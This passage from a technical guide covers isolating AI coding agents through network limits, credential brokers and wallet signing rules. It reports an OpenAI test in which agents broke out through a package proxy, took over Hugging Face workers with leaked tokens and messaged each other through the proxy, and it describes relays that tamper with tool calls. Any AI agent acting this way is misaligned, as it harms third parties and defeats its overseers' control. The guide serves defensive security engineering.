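The interpreter could reach those files because it had a cloud role. The default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read every file stored in the account and had full access to the account's DynamoDB databases and stored secrets. BeyondTrust says a code interpreter should never have such broad access. If the role had been limited to one harmless folder, the same network gap would have exposed only that folder.

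AWS replied that the service was "operating as expected". Sandbox mode lets code use S3, Amazon's file storage service, and AWS said the code needed name lookups to find S3. The company changed its description of the mode, and *Resource management* now describes it as having only "limited external network access". AWS advised customers who wanted complete isolation to use VPC mode, in which they configure the network themselves.

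The history makes this answer less convincing. BeyondTrust reported the problem in September 2025, and AWS deployed a fix on 1 November but had withdrawn it by 17 November, citing "other factors". In December, AWS decided to change the documentation instead. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS closed the gap on 15 April. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* confirms that the interpreter can now look up only the names it needs for S3. The service therefore never needed unrestricted lookups, although the withdrawn fix suggests that limiting them was harder than it sounds.

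The later fix was a tighter network boundary, but it didn't close every route. Sonrai Security found that the interpreter could also exchange data with S3 storage belonging to other customers, so an attacker could use the one service AWS had deliberately left available. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told Infosecurity Magazine that the case shows network boundaries are "architecturally insufficient" for agents that run code. That goes too far, because the fix itself relied on a network boundary.

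DNS lookups can also leave a sandbox in VPC mode if the customer hasn't added a DNS filter, as Gębala's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* reports from a test on 26 April. AWS's *Network architecture* describes a filter that permits lookups only for names on an allowlist. Its observation mode records other lookups without blocking them, which helps a developer draw up the list but doesn't protect any data.

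NVIDIA recommends restricting sandboxes to trusted DNS servers. Those servers also have to refuse domain names that aren't on the allowlist, because an ordinary DNS server passes the query on to whoever runs the domain. In the trading app's case, the filtering proxy can do all the DNS lookups, so the developer can disable them inside the sandbox.

### The package proxy in the Hugging Face breach

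OpenAI's test environment limited direct connections more tightly, but its agents got out through a service they were allowed to use. In July 2026, the company was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can exploit known software flaws. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package proxy.

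A package proxy keeps copies of software packages. When someone requests a package it doesn't have, it fetches the package from a public registry. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the breach that the proxy was meant to let agents install what they needed while reducing their contact with the outside. The agents could therefore always reach a program that was connected to the internet.

The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory that let them send requests through it and, at times, take control of it. They first reached the internet this way in late May, and gained administrator rights over the proxy a month later. After their activity made it unavailable on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the routes it knew to be vulnerable and restricted the requests agents could make. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way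 to reach the internet. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent from connecting to the internet, so the agent went through Artifactory instead.

Once outside, the agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the production workers that process its datasets. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

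The package proxy also connected the agents to each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. An agent could leave messages with only the permissions for installing packages. Two of the investigators work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research. They read the agents' messages and reasoning for themselves but didn't check OpenAI's report.

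OpenAI is therefore the main source for how its network failed, but some outside evidence supports its account. Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that Artifactory's maker later listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI.

Joshua Saxe, co-founder of Abundant Security, told Scientific American in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI probably should have cut the test environment off from the outside world, though he acknowledged that he didn't know the details of the set-up. This is good advice for tests of hacking ability, and preloaded packages could have replaced much of what Artifactory supplied. But cutting the connection would have left some agents without a tool they needed, and agents that got stuck were the most likely to look for a way out. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made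 up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

### GitLab's recommendations

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that if an agent can take over a destination on the allowlist, it can reach everything that destination can reach. In the earlier formula for effective permission, *S* would therefore include every site that Artifactory could contact. GitLab wrote before OpenAI published its report, and it links the July escape to a flaw that, according to OpenAI, agents had exploited in June. GitLab's four recommendations don't depend on this detail.

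One way to restrict the sandbox's network connections is to block every route through the package proxy that programs never use to download software, such as the routes for administration. OpenAI's repairs in early July were narrower and closed the routes it already knew to be vulnerable. GitLab's broader version would have left the agents less to attack, but some of the flaws were in the handling of packages, which a package proxy can't switch off.

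GitLab would also limit the package proxy's own connections to the registries it serves. This limit would probably have done the most to keep the agents off the open internet. A separate firewall has to enforce it, because an agent that controls the package proxy could change the proxy's settings. The registries also need scrutiny, because during the breach agents stored attack files and stolen credentials in an account at an outside service for software packages.

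The remaining recommendations are to monitor the proxy for unusual behaviour and to treat any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it faced the public internet. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI had also given many workloads the same Artifactory credential, which few companies would do for a service on the public internet.

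OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this environment. High-risk workloads now run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, one around the sandbox and another around the wider cluster, so a single failure shouldn't let an agent out. These workloads can't reach the internet directly or through another service, except through a cached internet service that OpenAI permits for specific tasks.

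### Filtering a blockchain node's interface

Applications usually connect to a blockchain through a node, one of the computers that maintain the shared record. Many developers rent access from a company that runs nodes. On Ethereum and similar networks, the application sends all its requests to one web address, and the body of each request names a method. For instance, `eth_getBalance` returns an account's balance, and `eth_sendRawTransaction` submits a signed transaction.

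A domain allowlist can't let an agent read balances while stopping it from making payments, because it has to permit both methods or neither. A rule that allows web downloads but refuses uploads would block balance queries too, because the application sends them as uploads.

A domain allowlist can often separate the test network from the real one, since many node companies give each network its own hostname. The trading app's developer can then allow only the Sepolia hostname. If a company uses one hostname for both networks and names the network later in the URL, the developer needs an inspecting proxy to tell them apart.

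An inspecting proxy can also filter by method. It reads the body of each request and permits only listed methods, such as those for checking balances, reading contract data and estimating fees. It must refuse unknown methods too, because some node companies add their own. Since one request can contain several calls, it must check each one separately.

This works for an app that only displays balances. The trading app's agent has to deploy contracts, however, and it submits a deployment with the same method as a payment. To tell them apart, the proxy has to decode the transaction:

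- **Network:** modern Ethereum transactions contain a number that identifies their network. The proxy can refuse any transaction that lacks Sepolia's number.
- **Recipient:** a transaction that deploys a contract has an empty recipient field, while an ordinary payment in ether names the account that receives the money.
- **Tokens:** a token payment names the token's contract as the recipient and puts the person who gets the tokens in the attached data. A proxy that reads only the recipient field could approve a payment to a thief.

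Even a perfect filter covers only the connection it inspects, so a signed transaction can still leave the sandbox in a project file. If the sandbox contains the real wallet key, filtering blocks some of the ways to lose the $10,000 but not all of them. If it contains only a test key, the filter is mainly useful for stopping the agent from using other people's accounts the way OpenAI's model did.

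### Which tasks need a live connection

Restrictions make an agent less useful when they block something its task requires. Podala Narasimha's paper reports no measurements of this loss of usefulness, but a developer can estimate it by checking which parts of the task the restrictions would block.

| Part of the trading app's task | Does it need a live connection? | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|
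| Editing code and running tests | No | Nothing, provided the tests use recorded prices |
| Installing libraries the app already uses | No | Preloaded copies |
| Installing a library the agent has just chosen | Usually not | A mirror of the registry, or a request to the developer |
| Reading documentation | Usually not | A saved copy, which may be out of date |
| Researching an unfamiliar error | Often | A saved collection of pages helps only if it contains the answer |
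| Saving changes to the repository | No | The developer uploads them after inspection |
| Deploying contracts to Sepolia | Yes | Nothing for the deployment itself, though a local test blockchain is enough for practice |

A mirror is a set of copies made in advance. It can hold back new versions for a few days, which gives other people time to discover malicious ones like those in the Nx attack. This also delays urgent security fixes. A cache keeps copies too, but it may fetch a page from the internet when the agent asks for it, so data can leave the sandbox in the request.

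In May, agents working on a separate research task used OpenAI's web cache to send requests to Hugging Face with login tokens they had found online. With these requests, they created a repository and set up their own small proxy. The cache was supposed to provide centrally controlled access to web content, but it also let agents change things on other people's systems. A developer who wants a read-only cache has to check that it refuses requests that make such changes, and that it doesn't fetch addresses the agent has made up.

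Refusing a connection that the task needs can also backfire. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access, which unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent worked on it for a long time, then tried unsuccessfully to get online by attacking Artifactory. OpenAI could have supplied the files beforehand with almost no effort.

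For the trading app, the developer can preload the libraries and documentation and allow connections only to a Sepolia node. Research is the hardest task to restrict this way because nobody knows beforehand which pages will be useful. The developer could run it in a second sandbox with wider internet access but no credentials or private code, then copy the findings across. The findings may contain planted instructions, but if the agent in the first sandbox followed them, it would have no real wallet to empty and could contact no outside service except the Sepolia node.

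## Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

If the developer uploads the agent's changes by hand, the sandbox needs no repository token, but the developer has to be there. Many developers would rather let the agent upload its own work, so that the code-hosting site runs its automated tests and the agent can fix whatever fails. These uploads require a token, but it can stay outside the sandbox.

### Possession and use

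An agent possesses a credential if it can read the secret, and it can use a credential if it can get a service to act on it. A token in an environment variable allows both. Possession is more dangerous because a copy of the secret works from any computer, even after the developer deletes the sandbox. An agent that can use a secret without reading it can no longer do so once it loses access to whatever holds the secret.

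Programmers already rely on this difference when they log in to other machines through SSH, a system for encrypted remote access. A program called an SSH agent, which is not an AI agent, holds the login key and uses it to log in on behalf of other programs. Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in small virtual machines, lets code in the virtual machine use the SSH agent on the developer's computer. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃”*, a Japanese report on an article by Docker, explains that code in the sandbox can't copy the key but can use it while the sandbox runs. Docker limits this use by allowing SSH connections only to addresses and ports on an allowlist.

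### One upload through a credential broker

A credential broker does the same for web requests. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends running one outside the agent's environment. Suppose the trading app's agent has fixed a bug and wants to upload the change:

1. The agent runs its usual upload command. The sandbox contains only a placeholder, a meaningless piece of text, and the request carries this where the token should be.
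2. The broker receives the request and compares its destination with the sites for which the developer stored the token. A request to any other site gets no token.
3. If the developer has written rules about operations, the broker checks those too. It might accept uploads to the trading app's repository and refuse requests to delete it.
4. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real token, forwards the request over an encrypted connection and records that it used the token.
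5. The site checks the token, stores the change and replies. The broker passes the reply to the agent.

Ghosh's system replaces the placeholder with the token in only one header, the labelled line of the request where the site expects the token. If it replaced the placeholder everywhere, an agent could write the placeholder in a public comment and the broker would publish the token. The system also removes the token from replies, in case a site repeats it.

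The broker can't add anything to a request it can't read, so it has to decrypt traffic, as the inspecting proxy described earlier does. Anthropic suggests an alternative, a custom tool that accepts upload commands from the agent and makes the authenticated request from outside the sandbox. This avoids decryption and can limit the agent to the operations it needs, but somebody has to build a tool for each service.

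### What the agent can still do through the broker

Because the sandbox never contains the token, nothing inside it can copy the token into a project file, send it to a stranger or save it for later. The Nx malware would have found only a placeholder. A broker also prevents accidental leaks like the printed secrets that Chen and colleagues found, because a printed placeholder does no harm. Such leaks can be hard to undo. Owners of 107 repositories removed secrets from their code after learning of the problem, but the same secrets remained in more than 50 independent copies of the projects.

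The agent can still misuse the token through the broker. If text on a web page leads the agent to add a flaw to the app and upload the change, the request goes to the right site and repository, so the broker adds the token. This makes the broker a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. A broker that checks only destinations would also let the agent delete the project's history or post private code publicly on the same site. Anthropic warns about giving an agent a permissive credential for an allowed domain.

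The earlier formula for effective permission does not include what the broker will do for the agent, so a designer has to count that separately. The broker removes the token from *C*, the credentials the agent can obtain, but the agent can still act on the repository because the broker accepts its requests without a credential.

### Scope, lifetime and identity

The developer can reduce the remaining risk by choosing a token with tighter limits. The code-hosting site enforces those limits, so they apply even if the broker fails.

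A narrowly scoped token covers few resources and permits few operations on them. *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test of how thieves treat restricted keys. Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 copies of a web server containing decoy AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic keys, and bots found the keys although nobody had advertised them. The bots emptied OpenAI and Anthropic accounts but never ran a model with any of the restricted keys. However, these thieves wanted free use of language models. Someone who wants the trading app's source code needs only a token that can read that repository.

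Short-lived tokens help most against thieves who wait before using them. In the first round of the experiment, bots used every AWS key within 15 minutes of publication, when a one-hour token would still have been valid. They tested the OpenAI keys but then left them alone for several weeks. About a month after the last publication, when a one-hour token would have expired, somebody emptied an account in less than a day.

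Attackers also collect secrets in bulk and sort them later. Clubic's *En dix jours, un pirate dérobe plus de 50 000 identifiants* describes an attacker who stole more than 50,000 secrets, including GitHub tokens and wallet keys, from at least 19,000 machines in November 2026, then checked which API keys still worked and what they permitted. A stolen secret stays usable until it expires or someone revokes it, even after the flaw that let the attacker in is fixed.

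When each task has its own identity, the agent acts under its own account instead of the developer's. In April, the sandbox provider Daytona (2026) published an advisory about a flaw that exposed, inside the sandbox, the credential of the account that launched it. Anyone who stole the credential would have had all of that account's permissions, including access to the customer's other sandboxes, and their requests would have looked like ordinary activity in the records. Daytona deployed a fix within five hours. With separate identities, the records show which task made a request, and the owner can cancel that task's access without interrupting other work.

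### The trading app's repository token

Suppose the developer has 12 repositories and a token that gives access to all of them for a year. Someone who copies it on the first day gets 12 × 8,760 = 105,120 repository-hours of access. A one-hour token for only the trading app's repository gives at most one repository-hour. These figures exaggerate the difference in harm, because an attacker can upload malicious code in less than a minute, but the task needs almost none of the extra access.

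| What happens | One-year token for 12 repositories, in the sandbox | One-hour token for one repository, in the sandbox | One-hour token for one repository, behind a broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware copies every secret it finds | The thief can change all 12 projects for up to a year | The thief can change the trading app for up to an hour | The thief gets a placeholder |
| The agent tries to change another project | It succeeds | The site refuses | The site refuses |
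| Planted text makes the agent upload a flaw to the app | It succeeds | It succeeds | It succeeds unless the broker's rules forbid it |
| Someone finds an old log a month later | Any token in it still works | Any token in it has expired | The log contains no token |

The developer can deal with the planted flaw by limiting the agent to its own branch, a parallel version of the code that reaches the app's users only after the developer merges it. But Ghosh points out that an agent's changes can include the automated workflows that run on the next upload. Those workflows may have access to other secrets, such as a token for publishing releases, so access to one repository can give an agent access to much more than its code. The broker or the site should refuse changes to the workflows.

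A service outside the sandbox can hold a longer-lived credential and use it to request new one-hour tokens. If the service renews the token whenever the agent asks, the short lifetime limits only someone who has copied the token, not the agent. The developer therefore also needs to set a time when renewals stop.

### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

A broker protects a secret only if it sends the secret only to destinations the developer approved. For about eleven weeks in 2026, Docker Sandboxes didn't properly check that destinations were approved.

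Docker Sandboxes keeps the developer's keys outside the virtual machine, and a proxy replaces placeholders with the real keys. Developers can install third-party kits, which are packaged agent configurations that specify where each key should go. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) reports that, from version 0.43.0 on 15 September, the software asked developers to approve a kit's use of a credential and recorded the approved domains. But Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found that the software never read the recorded domains again. It checked only whether the developer had approved a credential for that service, such as Anthropic, then sent the key to whatever domains the current version of the kit listed.

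Kennedy demonstrated this with a dummy key. He approved a kit that listed only Anthropic's server, then replaced it with a version that named a test server on his own machine. The next time he created a sandbox, the proxy sent the dummy key to the test server, unencrypted and without a new approval prompt. The attack didn't require breaking out of the virtual machine, and the network allowlist gave no protection because a malicious update could add its own server to the list.

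Docker fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-136998, in version 0.55.0 on 30 November. According to PCQuest, the new version enforces the approved destinations. Thirteen services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Google, shared the faulty code, although Kennedy tested only Anthropic's. The Hacker News knew of no attacks as of 1 December, but a victim would have had little reason to suspect one, because Docker's log recorded the connection as allowed and did not show that the proxy had added a key.

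Kennedy rated the flaw 6.9 out of 10 under the newest version of CVSS, the standard scale for rating software flaws, while Docker rated it 5.6. They differed on whether to count harm to the account behind a stolen key. Counting it, as Kennedy did, makes more sense here because the proxy exists to protect that key.

A one-hour token for the trading app would have reduced the damage by exposing only that app. Kennedy says a typical developer's GitHub token can change the developer's repositories. By default, Docker Sandboxes also makes a stored secret available to every sandbox on the computer, so a kit approved for one small project could leak a key that all the others use.

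The approval was also too broad because it wasn't tied to a particular kit or version (Faisal, 2026, *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys*). Endor Labs advises developers to check a kit again when they run it from a source whose contents can change, such as a branch or a folder. Using a fixed copy would prevent unnoticed updates.

Faisal describes another flaw Kennedy found in Docker Sandboxes. An agent could misuse the file-copying command to read or overwrite files outside its approved folders, including cloud credentials and login keys. A broker would not have protected keys that the agent could reach this way. Docker completed its fix on 3 November.

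### Services that relay requests to models

Secrets can also leak through the agent's conversation with its model. Some developers send that conversation through a relay, a service that offers models from several companies through one connection. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how a relay gives each customer a credential, then adds its own credential for the model company to each request before forwarding it. The relay is therefore a third-party credential broker. It has to decrypt requests to add the credential, so it can read every prompt, reply, command and output.

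Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 428 relays to see whether their operators abused this position. They bought access to 28 through online shops and found 400 free ones in public communities. Nine relays, one of them paid, inserted malicious code into tool calls, the parts of a model's reply that tell the agent's software what to run. Seventeen used AWS credentials the researchers had planted. One took ether from an account after obtaining a researcher's private key.

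Crosley (2026) adds in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* that all 17 relays that used the AWS credentials were free and that the ether was worth less than $50. Shou, one of the paper's authors, wrote on X that a relay had drained a client's $500,000 wallet, but the paper's abstract mentions only the researcher's key.

About 2% of the relays altered tool calls and 4% used the planted AWS credentials. Most relays in the sample were free, so these rates may not apply to established paid services. The true rates could also be higher, because the theft of a planted credential can be detected only when somebody uses it. Two relays altered replies only under certain conditions, which makes them harder to catch. Daniel Frances, writing for Coinspeaker, says some malicious behaviour began only after 50 or more calls, and cautions that the paper had not yet completed peer review.

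An altered tool call makes the agent run a command its model didn't generate. Crosley reports that none of the four agent frameworks the researchers tested, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, checked whether anyone had tampered with a reply. A credential broker wouldn't detect this, because the command's requests would come from inside the sandbox like any others. Liu and colleagues evaluated three defences that users can install themselves: a gate that blocks actions unless a policy allows them, screening of replies for anomalies, and a log that cannot be rewritten. The gate is the most useful for the trading app, because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. But none of the three stops a relay from reading the conversation.

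Even an honest relay can expose secrets if it forwards requests to a careless or dishonest one. Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected decoy relays and found 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. They also saw 401 sessions in which the agent was running without human approval, so an attacker in the same position could have inserted commands that nobody would check.

A secret in the model's context is exposed to every intermediary that handles the conversation. The runtime resends the message history at each step, so if a command prints a key at step 5 of a 50-step task, up to 45 later requests can contain it. Encryption between the developer and a relay doesn't protect the key from the relay itself.

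For the trading app, the broker keeps the repository token out of this traffic, as long as the project folder doesn't contain another copy. Ghosh's system leaves out common credential files when it copies a project into the virtual machine. Connecting directly to the model company removes the relay. A company that needs a relay can run its own, but it then has to maintain the software. Anthropic's guide lists LiteLLM as one option for adding credentials to requests, but in March 2026 somebody published two malicious versions that collected credentials and wallets, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026).

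The researcher's stolen wallet key had none of the limits that a developer can put on a repository token, so a service that holds a wallet key for an agent has to enforce limits itself.

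## Limiting what a wallet will sign

The trading app's agent deploys contracts only to a test network, so the developer can leave the $10,000 wallet disconnected and give the agent a key that has never held real funds. This protects the money better than any rule about what the wallet may sign, because any rule can contain a mistake.

### A blockchain inside the sandbox

Most of the agent's work doesn't need a public network either. The developer can run a local test blockchain, a program inside the sandbox that follows the same rules as Ethereum but involves no other computers. It starts with several accounts holding test coins with no real value and can confirm transactions almost immediately. If a deployment goes wrong, the agent restarts the program and tries again. A leaked key puts no money at risk, as long as nobody uses the same key on a real network.

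*GHIssueMarket* (Fouad and Maia, 2024) describes an early sandbox of this kind, in which programming agents hire each other. Each agent runs in its own container. The agents auction off tasks from GitHub, bid on them and pay each other through the Lightning Network, a system for small, fast Bitcoin payments. The payments run on a private Bitcoin test network, so no real money moves. The paper describes planned experiments but reports no results on how agents behave in such a market. The containers can also use outside models such as GPT-4o, which presumably requires a real API key.

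A local blockchain lacks the other users of a real network, where traders place orders around pending transactions to profit from them, contract owners change their code, and fees rise when the network is busy. A developer can test on a fork, which copies the real blockchain's contracts and balances but doesn't include later changes. Public test networks have other users and realistic delays, but thieves have little reason to attack them because their tokens are worthless. Some payment products also can't be tested there. For example, Circle, the company behind the dollar stablecoin USDC, offers spending limits for agent wallets only on real networks.

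### How a signing service handles a payment

Suppose the developer later asks the agent to buy price data for the app, about $50 worth a week, from a supplier that accepts only USDC. The wallet's $10,000 is in USDC, and it also holds a little ether for fees. The developer can put the key in a signing service outside the sandbox, which signs only transactions that satisfy its rules:

1. The agent sends a request that names the network, token, amount and recipient.
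2. The service compares the request with its rules and refuses it if it breaks one.
3. The service reserves the amount from the agent's remaining budget, so that two simultaneous requests can't both spend the same $50.
4. It signs the transaction. Some services split the key among several machines, so that no single machine can sign alone.
5. It sends the transaction to the network, or returns it to the agent to send, and records the payment.

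*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, counts money as spent once the signing service releases a signature, even if the payment hasn't reached the blockchain, because the agent could still send it later.

The agent must not be able to change the rules. Coinbase requires an API key with a separate permission for rule changes, according to its *Policy Engine* documentation, and the developer should keep that key out of the sandbox. Circle emails a confirmation code for each change, but an agent that can read the mailbox could confirm its own request. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) warns more generally about designs in which the agent, the rules and the signer share credentials or an environment, because one attack can then compromise all three.

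Rules can also undermine each other. Coinbase's service applies the first rule that matches a request and, as a safe default, refuses the request if none does. But Coinbase's *CDP Wallet Policies* gives an example in which one rule accepts payments of up to 1 ether to anyone and another accepts up to 2 ether to listed addresses. The list doesn't restrict payments of 1 ether or less, so a thief could request them repeatedly.

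The service also needs the full transaction so that it can check the amount and recipient before signing. A wallet's signature covers a hash, a short fingerprint of the transaction, and the service can't check those details from the hash alone. The developer should therefore disable the function that signs any hash the agent sends.

### Separate balances and spending caps

The simplest limit, which needs no special software, is for the developer to move $200 into a new wallet and connect only that wallet to the agent. Even if every other rule fails, the agent can lose only the $200 and any money added later. Automatic refills weaken this limit because, if the wallet is topped up whenever it runs low, the agent can eventually lose the other $9,800 too.

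A cap on each payment prevents a single enormous mistake like Lobstar Wilde's. But a cap that covered only SOL wouldn't have stopped that payment, because the agent sent a different token. So the service should refuse payments in any token that the developer hasn't capped.

The agent can also repeat a small payment. With a cap of $50 per payment and no other limit, 200 payments would empty the $10,000 wallet. A weekly cap slows this down. If *c* is the cap per period, *n* is the number of periods in which the agent can pay before somebody stops it, and *B* is the balance including later deposits, then the loss *L* satisfies

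*L ≤ min(B, n × c)*

With a cap of $100 a week, the agent would need 100 weeks to empty the wallet. But if the cap resets at a fixed time, the agent can spend $200 within minutes by paying $100 just before the reset and $100 just after. A rolling cap prevents this because it counts spending over the previous seven days at every request.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has recommended that wallet tools let AI spend at most $100 a day without human confirmation, according to TheCCPress' *Vitalik Buterin Urges $10 Cap on AI Crypto Wallet Transactions*. The headline gives the cap as $10, but the article gives it as $100. A $100 daily limit would be generous for an agent that needs $50 a week.

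### Allowlists of recipients and contracts

An allowlist suits this task because the agent has only one supplier to pay. The service compares the complete address, so it rejects a look-alike with the same first and last characters. Circle also offers blocklists, but these do little against thieves, who can create new addresses for free.

Contracts are harder to list safely. To exchange USDC for ether to pay fees, the agent has to call an exchange's contract, and that call may let the agent choose who receives the ether and the lowest amount it will accept. Planted text could make the agent send the ether to a stranger or accept almost nothing for its USDC, even though the developer approved the contract. AESP can also check which function the agent calls, but the service needs to check the recipient and the price too. Some contracts also let their owner replace the code behind an address,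 so the code may have changed since the developer approved the contract.

### Why an approval can cost more than the payment

Before an exchange can take the agent's USDC, the wallet has to give the exchange's contract an approval. Ruaro, Gritti and colleagues (2025), in *Approve Once, Regret Forever*, explain how this works under ERC-20, a standard for Ethereum tokens. The owner sets an allowance, and the contract can then withdraw tokens up to that amount without asking again. If *a* is the remaining allowance and *b* is the wallet's balance of the token, the most the contract can take is

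*min(a, b)*

Many users grant unlimited allowances, which saves them the fee for a new approval each time. *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* (2022) found that 60% of approval transactions on Ethereum were unlimited, although the share may have changed since. With an unlimited approval, a $50 exchange exposes all $10,000 of USDC in the wallet, plus any that arrives later. A cap on payments doesn't prevent this, because the approval itself moves no money.

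Approving a legitimate contract can still lead to a loss if the contract has a flaw. Ruaro and colleagues describe flaws that let attackers make a contract withdraw tokens from people who had approved it, which is another example of the confused deputy problem. They estimate that attackers have taken more than $65 million this way since 2020. They examined 424,676 contracts that had received approvals, using software that flagged 32,582 as potentially vulnerable and produced working test attacks against 410.

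In January 2026, attackers used approvals to take $13.43 million from users of Matcha Meta, a service that finds exchange prices. The service normally gave one-time approvals, but the victims had switched this setting off and directly approved contracts belonging to SwapNet, a separate company. Users who had kept one-time approvals lost nothing. The Block's *Matcha Meta users hit in $13.4 million SwapNet contract exploit* (2026) counts 20 victims, while Matcha Meta's *SwapNet Incident Post Mortem* gives 18. Live Bitcoin News' *How a Dormant Approval Enabled a $13.3M Ethereum Exploit* reports that one victim, who lost about $13.34 million, had granted the approval on 1 January and that the attacker emptied the wallet within seconds of the money arriving.

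The service should therefore allow approvals only to listed contracts and only for the exact amount of the exchange. It has to apply the same rule to permits, which are signed messages that grant an approval without the owner sending a transaction. If the service checks only transactions, the agent could grant an unlimited approval through a permit.

### Simulation and a second signature

Before signing, the service can run the transaction on a fork of the blockchain and see how the wallet's balances and approvals would change. This reveals an exchange that takes $50 and returns 50 cents, even if the request looked normal. But the service needs a rule for which changes are acceptable, and the result may differ when the real transaction runs later.

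The developer can also require a second signature on every payment or above some amount. The second key has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. The threshold should apply to the total over a day or a week, because the agent can get around a limit on single payments by splitting a large one into small parts. A second signature helps only if the signer examines the request, and people who receive many requests often stop reading them.

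### Rules on a server and rules in a contract

With an ordinary account, all these limits depend on the signing service, so a thief who copies the key can ignore them. *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)* says that Coinbase's wallet policies hold even if credentials are compromised, because Coinbase enforces them inside an enclave, a protected area of a processor. That is plausible if the stolen credential can only request signatures, but a thief with a credential that can change the policies could remove them.

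In a smart-contract account, code on the blockchain controls the funds and checks each request against its rules before carrying it out. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, describes how accounts under the ERC-4337 standard can check spending policies as well as signatures. If the contract gives the agent's key only limited powers, a thief who copies the key faces the same limits. The owner's key must stay outside the agent's sandbox, because its holder can usually change the rules. The contract's code can also have flaws.

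Coinbase's *Spend Permissions* describes how the owner of a smart-contract account can let another account spend up to a set amount of one token per period, for example 10 USDC a week, and can later revoke the permission. Spend permissions cover only token spending on Ethereum-compatible networks, while Coinbase's server policies cover more types of transaction and also work on Solana. A spend permission also has no setting for approved recipients, so on its own it would limit how much the agent could lose but not whom it could pay.

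The agent's key can also be temporary. *ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard way for an app to ask a wallet for a limited permission that expires at a set time. Under the draft, the wallet is responsible for enforcement and may grant something different from what the app requested, so the developer has to check the reply. MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions* describes a set-up in which the temporary account holds no tokens and exists only to request and use such permissions. Someone who steals the key can then spend only what remains of the allowance, and only until it expires.

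*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends combining the two approaches, with hard limits as close to the wallet as possible and a separate rules engine that keeps records. For the price data, the contract could enforce the weekly cap while the service checks the supplier's address and the amount. If the service failed, the contract would still limit the loss to $100 a week.

### Proof-Gated Signing

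*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) addresses the delay between simulating a transaction and executing it. During that delay, a contract's owner might change its code, or a trader might move the price. Such changes, which Ghosh calls state drift, can make a transaction harmful after it has passed every check.

The system first simulates the transaction and records its effects on the wallet. A solver, a program that tests whether a mathematical statement can be false, then checks these effects against the owner's policy for all prices within 0.5% of the current ones. The main conditions are

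*L ≤ sV + f* and *W + L ≤ W*ₘₐₓ

*L* is the unexplained loss, which is the value that leaves the wallet minus what comes back and minus payments to approved recipients. *V* is the value that leaves, excluding those payments, and *W* is the loss so far in the session. Ghosh set *s* to 3%, *f* to $25 and *W*ₘₐₓ to $5,000. If the agent exchanges $1,000 of USDC for ether worth $985, the loss is $15 and the limit is 0.03 × 1,000 + 25 = $55, so the policy allows the exchange. If the ether is worth $900, the loss is $100 and the system refuses to sign. Separate rules cover leftover approvals, payments to unlisted people and changes in who owns the wallet's contracts.

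The system then turns the simulated result into conditions that the smart-contract account checks when the transaction runs, such as the minimum amount of ether it must receive. The solver must show that any outcome meeting these conditions also satisfies the loss limits. The account runs the transaction and the checks as a single operation, so if a condition fails, the blockchain undoes the whole transaction, although the sender still pays the fee.

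Ghosh tested this in 260 scripted scenarios, 140 of them harmful:

| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Harmless scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 71.4% | 83.3% |
| Simulation and policy check, without conditions at execution | 57.9% | 97.5% |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 93.6% | 97.5% |

The difference came largely from 50 scenarios with state drift. Simulation missed all of them and the allowlist missed 40, while no attacker gained anything under Proof-Gated Signing. The system failed in nine scenarios, where the agent made a series of poor trades, each losing about 1.8%. Every trade satisfied the policy, and the session budget held the total loss to between $4,530 and $4,760. An attacker could continue in the next session, and a budget of $5,000 would be far too large for the trading app's wallet.

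Ghosh designed both the attacks and the defence, and says the 93.6% isn't an estimate of real-world effectiveness. The test used simplified exchanges and a local blockchain. The budget can also block legitimate transactions, because it counts ordinary trading costs as losses. It refused nine of 200 harmless transactions across five sessions. The extra checks added about 41,000 gas, Ethereum's unit for charging fees, or roughly $1 at one of the prices Ghosh considers.

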